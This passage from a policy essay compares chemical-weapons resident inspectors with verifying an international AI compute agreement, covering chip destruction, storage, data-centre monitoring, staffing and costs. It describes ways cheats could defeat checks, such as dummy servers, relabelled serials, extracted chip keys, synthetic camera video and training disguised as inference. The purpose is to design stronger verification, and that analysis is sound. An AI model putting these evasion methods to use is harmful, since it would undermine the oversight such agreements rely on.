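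To close this gap, governments would have had to request inspections outside the plants and risk finding nothing, which would have embarrassed the accuser and might have helped the accused. The gap was not the resident inspectors' fault, and putting more of them in the plants would not have closed it.

### Why states destroyed their weapons

Inspectors probably had little influence on the decision to disarm, because the United States, India and South Korea had mostly decided to give up their weapons before any inspector arrived. The United States was already destroying weapons at Tooele when the treaty took effect, and it had agreed with Moscow in 1990 to make deep cuts. India and South Korea declared their own stockpiles and finished destroying them within their extended deadlines.

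Libya's declared stock remained intact even while inspectors were away. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*, the OPCW had recalled them from the idle plant, and all the remaining mustard was still there when they returned in November 2011. This is only weak evidence that inspectors were unnecessary, because the stock sat at a remote desert site and thieves may never have tried to take it.

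Syria is a better test, because the OPCW dealt with two different governments there. Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of military force, gave up the chemicals he had declared and hid other parts of his programme. Outside pressure was therefore enough to get an unwilling government's declared stock destroyed, but not to uncover what it had hidden. The new government says it arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. OPCW teams found the hidden munitions within 18 months of Assad's fall.

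Officials have also given much of the credit to the states. The OPCW attributes the elimination of Libya's weapons to the determination of Libya and the international community, with its own verification in a supporting role. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited the 2026 discovery in Syria to the OPCW's persistence, the new government's compliance and pressure from the Security Council. The contrast between the two Syrian governments supports this view, although diplomats have reasons to flatter a cooperative host.

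Inspectors probably mattered more to how far other governments trusted the process. Russia and the United States destroyed their stocks over two decades in which their relations were often poor, and each could follow the other's progress through the inspectors' figures. Without those figures, either might have slowed down or kept a reserve in case the other was cheating. Foreign donors to the Russian programme would also have had less assurance that their money was being spent on destroying weapons.

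It is hard to say how large this effect was, because the Convention required inspectors at every possessor state's plant, which left none without them for comparison. The closest case is Nanjing, where the work went ahead with only quarterly visits. But China could watch Japan's weapons there because they were on its own soil, while neither the United States nor Russia could watch the other's plants in that way.

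## Sites where AI chips are destroyed or stored

An agreement to limit AI development would also have to reassure rivals, most likely the United States and China. It would probably work through AI chips, because developers need thousands of them to train an advanced model and inspectors can count them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that limiting computing power lets governments act before anyone builds a dangerous model, whereas tests of finished models can miss failures that nobody has foreseen. The paper names the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the precedents for its proposal.

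Governments might gather chips at a few sites so that inspectors can reach them all. They might also store chips whose use inspectors can't confirm, and destroy any that are broken, surplus or too risky to keep.

### What the 2025 draft agreement requires

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in mid-2025. A technical body would coordinate inspections under a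 council initially made up of the United States and China.

The draft measures computing power against the H100, an Nvidia chip. Its main rules cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025:

- Within 120 days, each state must find these chips, gather them in declared facilities and submit a register with their locations, types, numbers and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days.
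- A state must give 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips. The technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
- If the technical body can't tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, the state must switch them off. Inspectors or other approved methods then continually confirm that they stay off.
- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. A state may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission.
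- A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that time it has to hand over its chips or make them permanently unusable.

Monitoring would start on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, where inspectors would try to stop anyone smuggling chips out. It would reach sites with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest groups of chips could take two years.

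Destruction has only a minor place in this plan. Scher and colleagues would rather keep most chips running under supervision so that people can continue using existing AI services. They acknowledge a drawback. If governments instead dismantled the chips and chip factories, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it. Governments that wanted a more cautious agreement could reasonably choose destruction for that reason, and would then need the detailed rules that the draft leaves to a future annex.

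The draft borrows challenge inspections, procedures for settling disputes and much of its withdrawal clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also cites the Convention's ban on transfers and its requirement that states declare former production facilities, of which they declared 97. It does not cite the resident inspectors at destruction plants, although they are the closest precedent for its clause on supervised destruction.

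### Adapting the checks at a destruction plant

Most of the checks at a chemical weapons plant have an equivalent at a site that destroys chips.

| Step | At a chemical weapons plant | At a chip destruction site |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment notice | Types and quantities, at least four hours before departure | A list of serial numbers, sent before the truck leaves |
| Count | Munitions counted in the holding area | Every chip scanned and compared with the register |
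| Identity | Samples of agent from selected munitions | An electronic test of each working chip |
| Destruction | Burning, neutralisation or detonation | Shredding, grinding or melting |
| Residue | Laboratory tests of liquid; inspection of cut metal | Inspection of fragments |
| Reconciliation | A balance of weights, with some measurement error | A list of serial numbers, with no error allowed |

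The last row is a real advantage. Chips come in whole numbers, so the account should close exactly, with no gauge error to hide a loss:

chips on the register = chips destroyed + chips still stored + chips moved with approval

If one chip is missing, someone has to explain where it went.

Inspectors' work would also be easier. They wouldn't need protective suits or medical clearance for nerve agent, and could stand next to the machine instead of watching it from a trailer. An operator could stop the line for a disputed chip without leaving a dangerous liquid half treated. Destruction would take seconds or minutes, and inspectors wouldn't have to track tanks of hydrolysate shipped to Texas.

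Chips are much easier to steal and sell than artillery shells. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) puts their value at $12.1 million, or about $400,000 each. If each server held eight chips, that is about $50,000 per chip, including a share of the server's other parts. A worker could carry a chip out in a bag, and smugglers already know where to find buyers. Vehicle searches at the gate were enough to catch someone driving off with a drum of mustard agent, but chip sites would have to search people as well.

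Destroying a chip, like destroying a chemical weapon, also destroys the evidence of what it was. After a chip is shredded, an inspector can't match the fragments to a serial number or tell whether they came from a working chip or a good copy. Inspectors have to test each chip first and then keep it in sight or under seal until it enters the shredder, because a dishonest operator could otherwise swap it for a dummy on the way. A chip destruction site therefore needs inspectors present continuously while it is operating, even though it lacks the hazards that complicated the job at Pueblo.

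### Proving that a chip is genuine

Smugglers may already have tried to fool inspectors with dummy servers. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men put thousands of non-working replicas in storage sites in Southeast Asia after the real servers had gone. They allegedly did this for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some replicas for a U.S. government inspection. One defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so they could move them to the replicas.

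That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (ServerNews, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* (Tom's Hardware).

Counting serial number labels would therefore prove little. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen, check the labels for tampering and make sure the equipment works. For stronger proof, it recommends cryptographic attestation. An advanced chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to answer a challenge from the inspector, which a dummy can't do because it has no key.

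Attestation has two weaknesses at a destruction site. First, it works only when the chip has power, so the site needs a test bench with compatible servers, and broken chips will fail even if they are genuine. Second, a government might extract a chip's key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone with the key could fake the chip's location. A cheaper device with the key could presumably fake the chip's identity too. Inspectors could also time the chip on a calculation that the cheaper device would take much longer to finish.

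To check broken chips, inspectors would have to rely on X-rays, the markings on the parts and maintenance records. A state might exploit this by declaring working chips broken and sending dummies in their place. Inspectors could partly guard against this by comparing the number of chips declared broken with the normal failure rate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 450 broken ones a year, and a claim of 5,000 would need investigating. The site could keep the 450 in a sealed container until a visiting team came to watch their destruction, which would take a day or so.

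### What an agreed end point would have to specify

The draft agreement allows a state to destroy chips or make them "permanently inoperable". This could cause the same trouble as the Convention's "essentially irreversible" did over Russia's neutralised agent. An annex could avoid most of that trouble by settling these points before the first chip arrives:

- **Parts.** The processor must go, and so must its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside it. Two or three companies dominate production of this memory, so salvaged pieces could be valuable to a state trying to build chips in secret. Heat sinks and metal frames could go for ordinary recycling.
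- **Fragment size.** Engineers would have to find out how large a piece of processor or memory can be and still work, then set the limit well below that. Inspectors could pass all the waste through a sieve and examine a sample of it under a microscope.
- **Excluded methods.** A software lock, a cut connector or a drilled hole may stop a chip today and leave a skilled repairer something to work with. The annex should list the methods that count, and require tests before adding another.
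- **Partial failures.** If a machine jams, the damaged chips should stay on the register until they have gone through again.
- **Credit.** The state should get credit for a batch once inspectors have reconciled its serial numbers and passed its fragments. Recycling the metal afterwards should have no bearing on the total.

Weighing the waste would be a poor way to confirm that chips had been destroyed. The processor and memory make up only a small part of the weight of a chip module with its heat sink, so the waste would weigh almost the same if someone had removed them beforehand. A chip site therefore has to rely on inspection before shredding, where a plant that drained its munitions could use a scale.

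### Destroying 100,000 chips

A simple example gives an idea of how many inspectors this would take. It rests on these assumptions:

- The state has declared 100,000 chips. All of them are at one site, and workers have already taken them out of their servers.
- The site has one destruction line, which runs for ten hours a day, seven days a week, without breakdowns.
- Five inspectors arrive seven days before destruction starts, to install equipment and check the inventory. They stay for three days afterwards to close the account.
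- The inspector-days cover only time at the site. Travel, training and leave are extra.

The total is then 5 × (100,000 ÷ chips destroyed per day + 10). The rates in the table are illustrative, because the actual rate would depend on the agreed end point and the machinery.

| Chips destroyed per day | Days of destruction | Days on site | Inspector-days | Time available per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
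| 250 | 400 | 410 | 2,050 | 144 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100 | 110 | 550 | 36 seconds |
| 4,000 | 25 | 35 | 175 | 9 seconds |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 3.6 seconds |

Speeding up the line saves a lot of inspector time at first, then very little. Going from 250 to 1,000 chips a day saves 1,500 inspector-days, while going from 4,000 to 10,000 saves only 75. The faster rates also leave inspectors hardly any time to look at each chip. Two of the five inspectors, each checking chips for eight hours a day at 30 seconds per chip, can check 1,920 a day. Above that rate, the team needs more people or automatic scanners it can trust.

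About 1,000 chips a day therefore seems a sensible rate for a team of five. At that rate, the work would take 550 inspector-days, about 0.2 per cent of the number the OPCW used at chemical weapons plants. At the roughly €320 a day that the OPCW recovered in 2012, the inspectors would cost €176,000. The chips would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. Breakdowns would probably affect the number of inspector-days more than anything else. If the line stood idle every other day and the inspectors stayed, the work would take 1,050 inspector-days.

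A larger programme would be limited mainly by how many inspectors were available at once. If a state destroyed a million chips at ten such sites simultaneously, the work would take only 5,500 inspector-days in total, but it would need 50 inspectors at the same time for almost four months. The OPCW had an average of 40 inspectors at destruction plants in 2010, after more than a decade of recruiting and training. Using a single site would reduce the number needed to five but extend the work to nearly three years.

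None of these figures covers chips that a state has failed to declare. Inspectors at the destruction line would never see those chips, as with Libya's hidden shells. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and even the low figure equals the whole stock in the example.

### Whether stored chips need resident inspectors

Sealed, powered-down chips stay in one place, like weapons in a depot, so inspectors could detect a loss by counting them again later. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors count the chips at a site and install security cameras to make sure none are removed.

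Missing chips could be used for prohibited training before the next visit. According to Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s, used efficiently, could reach the draft's training limit in 11.7 days, which is equivalent to 11,700 days of work for a single chip. Dividing 11,700 by the number of days before anyone notices a theft gives the number of chips a cheat would need to reach the limit in that time.

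The next table compares four arrangements for one store. It assumes that each visit takes five inspectors one week, or 35 inspector-days, which is about the average for a chemical weapons depot in 2012.

| Arrangement | Longest delay before inspectors confirm a loss | H100s that could reach the limit in that time | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visit every three months | 90 days | 130 | 140 |
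| A visit every month | 30 days | 390 | 420 |
| A visit every three months, with live alarms | 2 days | 5,850 | 140, plus call-outs |
| Five resident inspectors | 1 day | 11,700 | 1,825 |

If inspectors visited only once a quarter, a state would need to take only 130 out of 100,000 chips to finish a prohibited training run before the next visit. If it took 10,000 chips the day after a visit, it could do 77 times the permitted amount of training before inspectors returned.

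Someone could move that many chips quickly. The Department of Justice alleges that the Super Micro defendants diverted about $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. If each server held eight chips and was worth as much as those in the Malaysian seizure, that is roughly 10,000 chips in about three weeks. The thief would also need somewhere to run them. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 would need seven megawatts before cooling, which might attract attention. But a government could prepare a hidden site in advance, and 130 chips would fit in an ordinary office building.

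Live alarms close most of this gap without resident inspectors. Inspectors could pack the chips in sealed crates, away from servers and heavy power cables, because chips left in their racks could be used again without leaving the building. They could also put cameras on the crates and doors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident enclosures and routine inspection of a random sample for monitoring devices in data centres, and the same approach would suit crates. The draft agreement suggests inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of an international airport, so two days is a reasonable allowance for a team on standby.

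Inspectors with access to the warehouse's surveillance cameras might also have caught the dummy-server fraud in progress, because the cameras recorded the men changing the labels. But a state with good AI could show inspectors fake video. Avellar and Grunewald regard synthetic video as a serious threat and suggest pairing cameras with laser scanners, so that a cheat would have to fool two independent systems at once. For working chips, they favour checking location by timing a chip's replies to distant servers, but that method can't be used here because a chip without power can't reply.

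Alarms show only that nobody has moved the crates since inspectors sealed them, so the first inventory has to establish that the chips inside are genuine. A small sample could easily miss a few dummies. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were dummies, testing 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 130 were dummies, the chance would fall to 32 per cent, and inspectors would have to test about 2,300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again. It would be safer to test every working chip as it goes into its crate and to keep inspectors present until the last crate is sealed.

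Cost is a weak reason not to station inspectors permanently at a large chip storage site. At the OPCW's 2012 rate, five inspectors would cost about €584,000 a year, or roughly 0.02% of the cost of the chips. Finding enough inspectors would be harder. In the OPCW's experience, keeping five inspectors at a site all year requires employing 15 to 19, so ten sites would need 150 to 190, more than the 119 inspectors the OPCW trained in 2012.

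The best arrangement is probably to keep resident inspectors at the few largest stores, where a delay of even two days could matter, and to rely on alarms and visits at the others. Every store would need inspectors on site while chips were arriving, leaving or being tested. It would also make sense to send residents to any store whose government had announced it was leaving the agreement.

Resident inspectors and alarms could quickly alert other governments if a government broke the seals and took its chips back, but they could not stop it. Destroying the chips removes that danger and takes less effort over time. In the example, inspectors could watch the destruction of all 100,000 chips in 550 inspector-days, while resident inspectors guarding the same chips would need more than three times as many every year. Long storage therefore makes sense mainly if governments expect to switch the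 chips on again.

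## Data centres that stay in permitted use

Governments would probably let most AI chips keep running at permitted-use sites, which are data centres that an agreement allows to run on condition that their chips stay there and do only allowed work. These sites would be much harder to monitor than a destruction plant, where the work eventually ends and inspectors can test the liquid and look at the cut metal along the way. A data centre's work has no set end date, and an inspector walking between the racks would see the same machines whether they were answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model.

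Most proposals for such agreements include inspectors there anyway. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and five included tamper-proof cameras. It does not cover who would employ the inspectors.

### What inspectors could see for themselves

Resident inspectors could confirm that the declared chips are present by picking a serial number from the register, walking to the rack and asking to see the chip. Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of check as highly feasible within a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a version without inspectors on site, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would help show that a chip is still in the right country, which is what export controls require. But the deadline would give a government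 time to fetch the chip from a hidden building a few hours away, whereas a resident inspector could ask to see it within minutes.

Inspectors could also watch the gates. Scher and Thiergart propose routing everything that enters or leaves the site through a few entrances that both sides monitor, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to at some missile plants under the START nuclear treaty. They rate this as highly feasible within two years because ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough. A working data centre has much more traffic than a chip store. At the failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about nine a week, and staff would also bring in cables, cooling parts and whole new servers. Each repair gives someone a reason to open a machine, so inspectors would need to check what went in and what came out.

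Cameras inside the building would point at the chips and their connections, and could show someone swapping a chip or rewiring a rack. Data centres already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a check from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their drawings, starting during construction, to look for hidden rooms and pipes. A hidden room in a data centre could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so another 1,000 hidden chips would add only 1 per cent. Inspectors could easily miss that, especially at a site that mixes old and new chips.

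The feasibility ratings need some caution because Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them and assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "high" rating means only that they know of no major technological obstacle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists cameras and design checks only as supplements to stronger evidence, because such measures either cover too little or leave a determined state a way to evade them.

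### Evidence about the computation

None of these checks reveals what the chips are calculating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harm before it happens. That is a fair point about harm. But if an agreement limits the amount of computing used for training, inspectors do have something to measure. They could draw up an account like the one for chemical agent:

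chip-hours available = verified permitted work + time switched off + unexplained chip-hours

The operator would declare its large computing jobs and keep enough data to repeat them. Inspectors would choose segments at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years to develop. Power sensors, or devices that record the traffic between chips, would help show whether the chips did any work beyond the declared jobs.

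Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a less intrusive check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with undeclared training. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. Inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

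At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 per cent in this account could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which could reach the draft agreement's training limit in 11.7 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that external sensors suit rules that can tolerate fairly large errors. The draft's limit is probably too low to enforce with these sensors alone.

Inspectors could instead learn what permitted work looks like. They would review the code once while measuring the chips' power use, and afterwards monitor only the power. Scher and Thiergart think that without this baseline, an operator could disguise training as inference (running a finished model), for example by slowing the training by 20 per cent.

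Resident inspectors would be more useful for checking physical limits on what the chips can do. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge sets of corrections, called gradients, whereas answering a question in text requires very little data to go in or out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the network equipment and keep cameras on the cables without seeing any code.

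If each training step produced 200 gigabytes of gradients and a pod could send 10 megabytes a second, sending one step's gradients would take about five and a half hours. A run of 10,000 steps would take more than six years. These figures are illustrative, and better software could change them quickly. If engineers compressed the gradients a hundredfold, the same run would take 23 days.

Slow connections also do not prevent training inside a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s could reach the draft agreement's training limit in about 91 days. Pods of 16 would need two years, but smaller pods would have trouble running the largest existing models. This method therefore works better with a higher limit than the draft proposes.

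The easiest condition to verify is that a chip is switched off. Inspectors can see that a server is unplugged or, in Scher and Thiergart's example, that the chips are stacked on a table.

### Whether instruments could replace most inspectors

In the 1980s, Sweden hoped that sensors and periodic visits could replace resident inspectors at destruction plants. The case for instruments is stronger at a data centre because people would be too slow. A site with 100,000 H100s already has the power and connections it needs for training. If its operator switched every chip to prohibited work, the site could reach the draft's limit in less than three hours, and an inspector who reviewed the records the next morning would find out too late. Only limits built into the equipment, or alarms linked to an automatic shutdown, could reliably stop such a run.

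Scher and colleagues expect the number of inspections to fall over time. Inspectors would start with ongoing physical access to the chips, and governments would cut back inspections as chips gained tamper-resistant monitoring features. One such feature is a licence that the chip must renew regularly to keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten also think this would reduce inspectors' involvement.

Today's chips may not be secure enough for this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so governments might have to replace millions of chips. Separate sensors would avoid some of these problems, but precise monitoring might require one per chip. Someone would also have to install the sensors, check their seals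 and open a random sample to look for tampering.

Instruments will probably have to supply most of the evidence at a data centre, with inspectors there to check that the instruments are accurate and have not been tampered with. Inspectors would also oversee deliveries and repairs, and investigate alarms while the evidence was fresh. That work needs continuous presence mainly at the largest sites and during the early years, before anyone has much experience with the equipment.

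### Staffing twenty sites

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that governments could start physical inspections now, but that these take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. OPCW inspectors did monitor destruction plants continuously, so the real obstacle is the labour.

Keeping five inspectors at each of twenty sites would take 20 × 5 × 365 = 36,500 inspector-days a year. That is about 2.5 times what the OPCW used at destruction plants in 2010. At that rate, the cumulative total would exceed the OPCW's total for destruction plants over the whole programme in less than seven years. The last column of the table is based on the OPCW's experience that it takes 15 to 19 employees to keep five inspectors at a site.

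| Sites with five residents | Inspector-days a year | Compared with OPCW plants in 2010 | Inspectors employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,125 | 0.6 times | 75–95 |
| 20 | 36,500 | 2.5 times | 300–380 |
| 50 | 91,250 | 6.3 times | 750–950 |
| 100 | 182,500 | 12.5 times | 1,500–1,900 |
| 335 | 611,375 | 42 times | 5,025–6,365 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and the last row uses the low end. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Many of these sites hold few AI chips, but the draft agreement would also monitor much smaller groups of chips. Nobody is likely to recruit several thousand inspectors, so an agreement would have to limit the number of sites, the number of resident inspectors or both.

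Twenty sites could hold all the world's AI chips only if governments moved the chips into enormous complexes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is about a million per site. A million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Five inspectors might also be too few for such a complex. If two of them checked chips for eight hours a day, at 30 seconds per chip, they would need about 17 months to check every chip, so they would have to rely on random samples.

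A mixed arrangement would need far fewer people. If inspectors lived at the four largest of the 20 sites, and teams of five visited the other 16 for a week every quarter, the work would take 9,540 inspector-days a year, about two-thirds of the OPCW's effort in 2010. Those 16 sites would have no inspector for most of the year, so the arrangement makes sense only if the instruments there are reliable.

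### Paying for work without an end date

Full coverage of twenty sites would cost €11.7 million a year at the €320 a day that the OPCW recovered in 2012. That rate excludes most of the cost of running an inspectorate. Dividing the OPCW's entire 2012 spending by its 119 trained inspectors gives a high estimate of about €572,000 each. Employing 300 to 380 people at that rate would cost €172–217 million a year. If each site held 100,000 chips, the annual cost would be between €6 and €109 per chip. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so even the high figure is affordable.

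Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's possessor-pays rule, a state could stop paying once it had destroyed its weapons. A data centre would need inspections for decades, but it would also earn money. The simplest way to fund the inspections would be to charge operators a fee as a condition of running their chips. If the fee rose with the number of sites, companies would have a reason to concentrate their chips in a few places, which would reduce the number of inspectors needed.

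Operators should pay in advance. Possessor states often paid the OPCW late, and the OPCW cut other inspections when money ran short. Late payment by a large country, whether from carelessness or to apply pressure, would do even more harm to an inspectorate with 300 permanent staff. A common fund with a year's costs in reserve would partly protect it.

Membership contributions would spread the cost more widely, and every country would benefit from the monitoring. But many governments would object to paying for inspectors at profitable American and Chinese data centres. Contributions could reasonably pay for headquarters and training, and operators' fees for the work at the sites.

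### Commercial and military secrets

A data centre, unlike a tank of neutralised mustard agent, holds valuable secrets. The most valuable are a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the code that produced them. Scher and Thiergart warn that this information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Re-running a declared job requires access to the weights and code, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their draft risks leaking them.

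*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a room with two layers of control. The inspectors' side would supply and secure the computers inside. The host would guard the outer room, block its communications and search people as they left. The host's data would go in, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights very well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If inspectors could send out one megabyte a day, copying the model would take about 2,700 years. Ideas are harder to protect, because an inspector who has read the code might remember a new training method and explain it in a paragraph. The host could reduce this risk by allowing only automatic tests agreed in advance, but then inspectors could not follow up on anything odd. The paper suggests that AI auditors might eventually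 be able to follow up, since the two sides could wipe the auditors' memory afterwards.

Military work would be harder to accommodate. Even without seeing the code, a rival's inspectors might learn something from how many chips a defence ministry uses and when it uses them. Governments would probably ask for exemptions, but each exempt data centre would be an obvious place for prohibited training. An agreement could limit exempt sites to a small number of chips. At larger military sites, governments could accept automatic tests and monitored gates without giving inspectors access to the code.

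A company or government would trust inspectors from a neutral organisation more than a rival's officials not to steal its secrets. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a neutral body could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. It suggests that a national verification office might hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

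### Familiarity between inspectors and staff

Resident inspectors would see the same engineers every day, perhaps for years. They might grow reluctant to report minor lapses or too ready to accept the site's explanations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an AI body modelled on the IAEA or the OPCW, so that it served the companies it was supposed to oversee. Funding inspections through operators' fees could add to this danger, because inspectors' jobs would depend on the sites staying open. OPCW inspectors' work at the destruction plants, by contrast, was due to end once the weapons were destroyed.

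Rotation would help. If 300 inspectors covered twenty sites in six-week stays, each would complete about three stays a year. With random assignments, an inspector would return to the same site only about once every seven years, and seven years is the OPCW's normal limit on service. But inspectors would keep arriving at unfamiliar sites and might not notice a rerouted cable. One or two people could stay at each site for a year to preserve knowledge of it, while a separate team from headquarters repeated some of their checks.

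Some familiarity between inspectors and staff would be useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends regular personal contact between them, because such contact makes it harder for a government to silence whistleblowers. An engineer who has seen a hidden project may be more willing to tell an inspector they know. For that to work, inspectors would need to talk to staff in private, which they could not do at Pueblo.

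### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have accepted something similar to resident inspectors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

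| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | OPCW inspectors at destruction plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Treaty |
| Subject | Models and company practice | Models and company practice | Weapons and their destruction |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | A right to enter all parts of the plant, with escorts and safety rules |
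| Publication | METR can publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently | Reports stay confidential |
| Host's control over the report | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Can add comments |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so the METR arrangement is its most generous.

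METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on confidential material from Anthropic, including a version of a company risk report with five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to tell readers wherever this evidence affected their conclusions. Treaty inspectors could do the same when they had to withhold details, so that other governments would at least know which findings they were taking on trust.

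These arrangements are evidence that a company can let outsiders close to its secrets and still allow them to criticise it in public. They do not test whether the United States would accept inspectors chosen partly by China, or the reverse. The evaluators look at how models behave and how companies manage risks, but they are not asked to count chips or prove that a data centre did no undeclared training.

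METR also works at two competing companies, so a leak from METR could expose both. It reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an inspectorate with access to every major data centre would attract much more capable attackers. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for a non-profit, but a treaty body would need reliable income for decades.

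The OpenAI and Anthropic rules on redaction would need changes before rival governments could use them. A host could reasonably remove a description of its code from a report, but it should not be able to remove the number of missing chips or unexplained chip-hours. It also should not be able to delay telling other governments these numbers, because a large site could finish a prohibited training run within hours.
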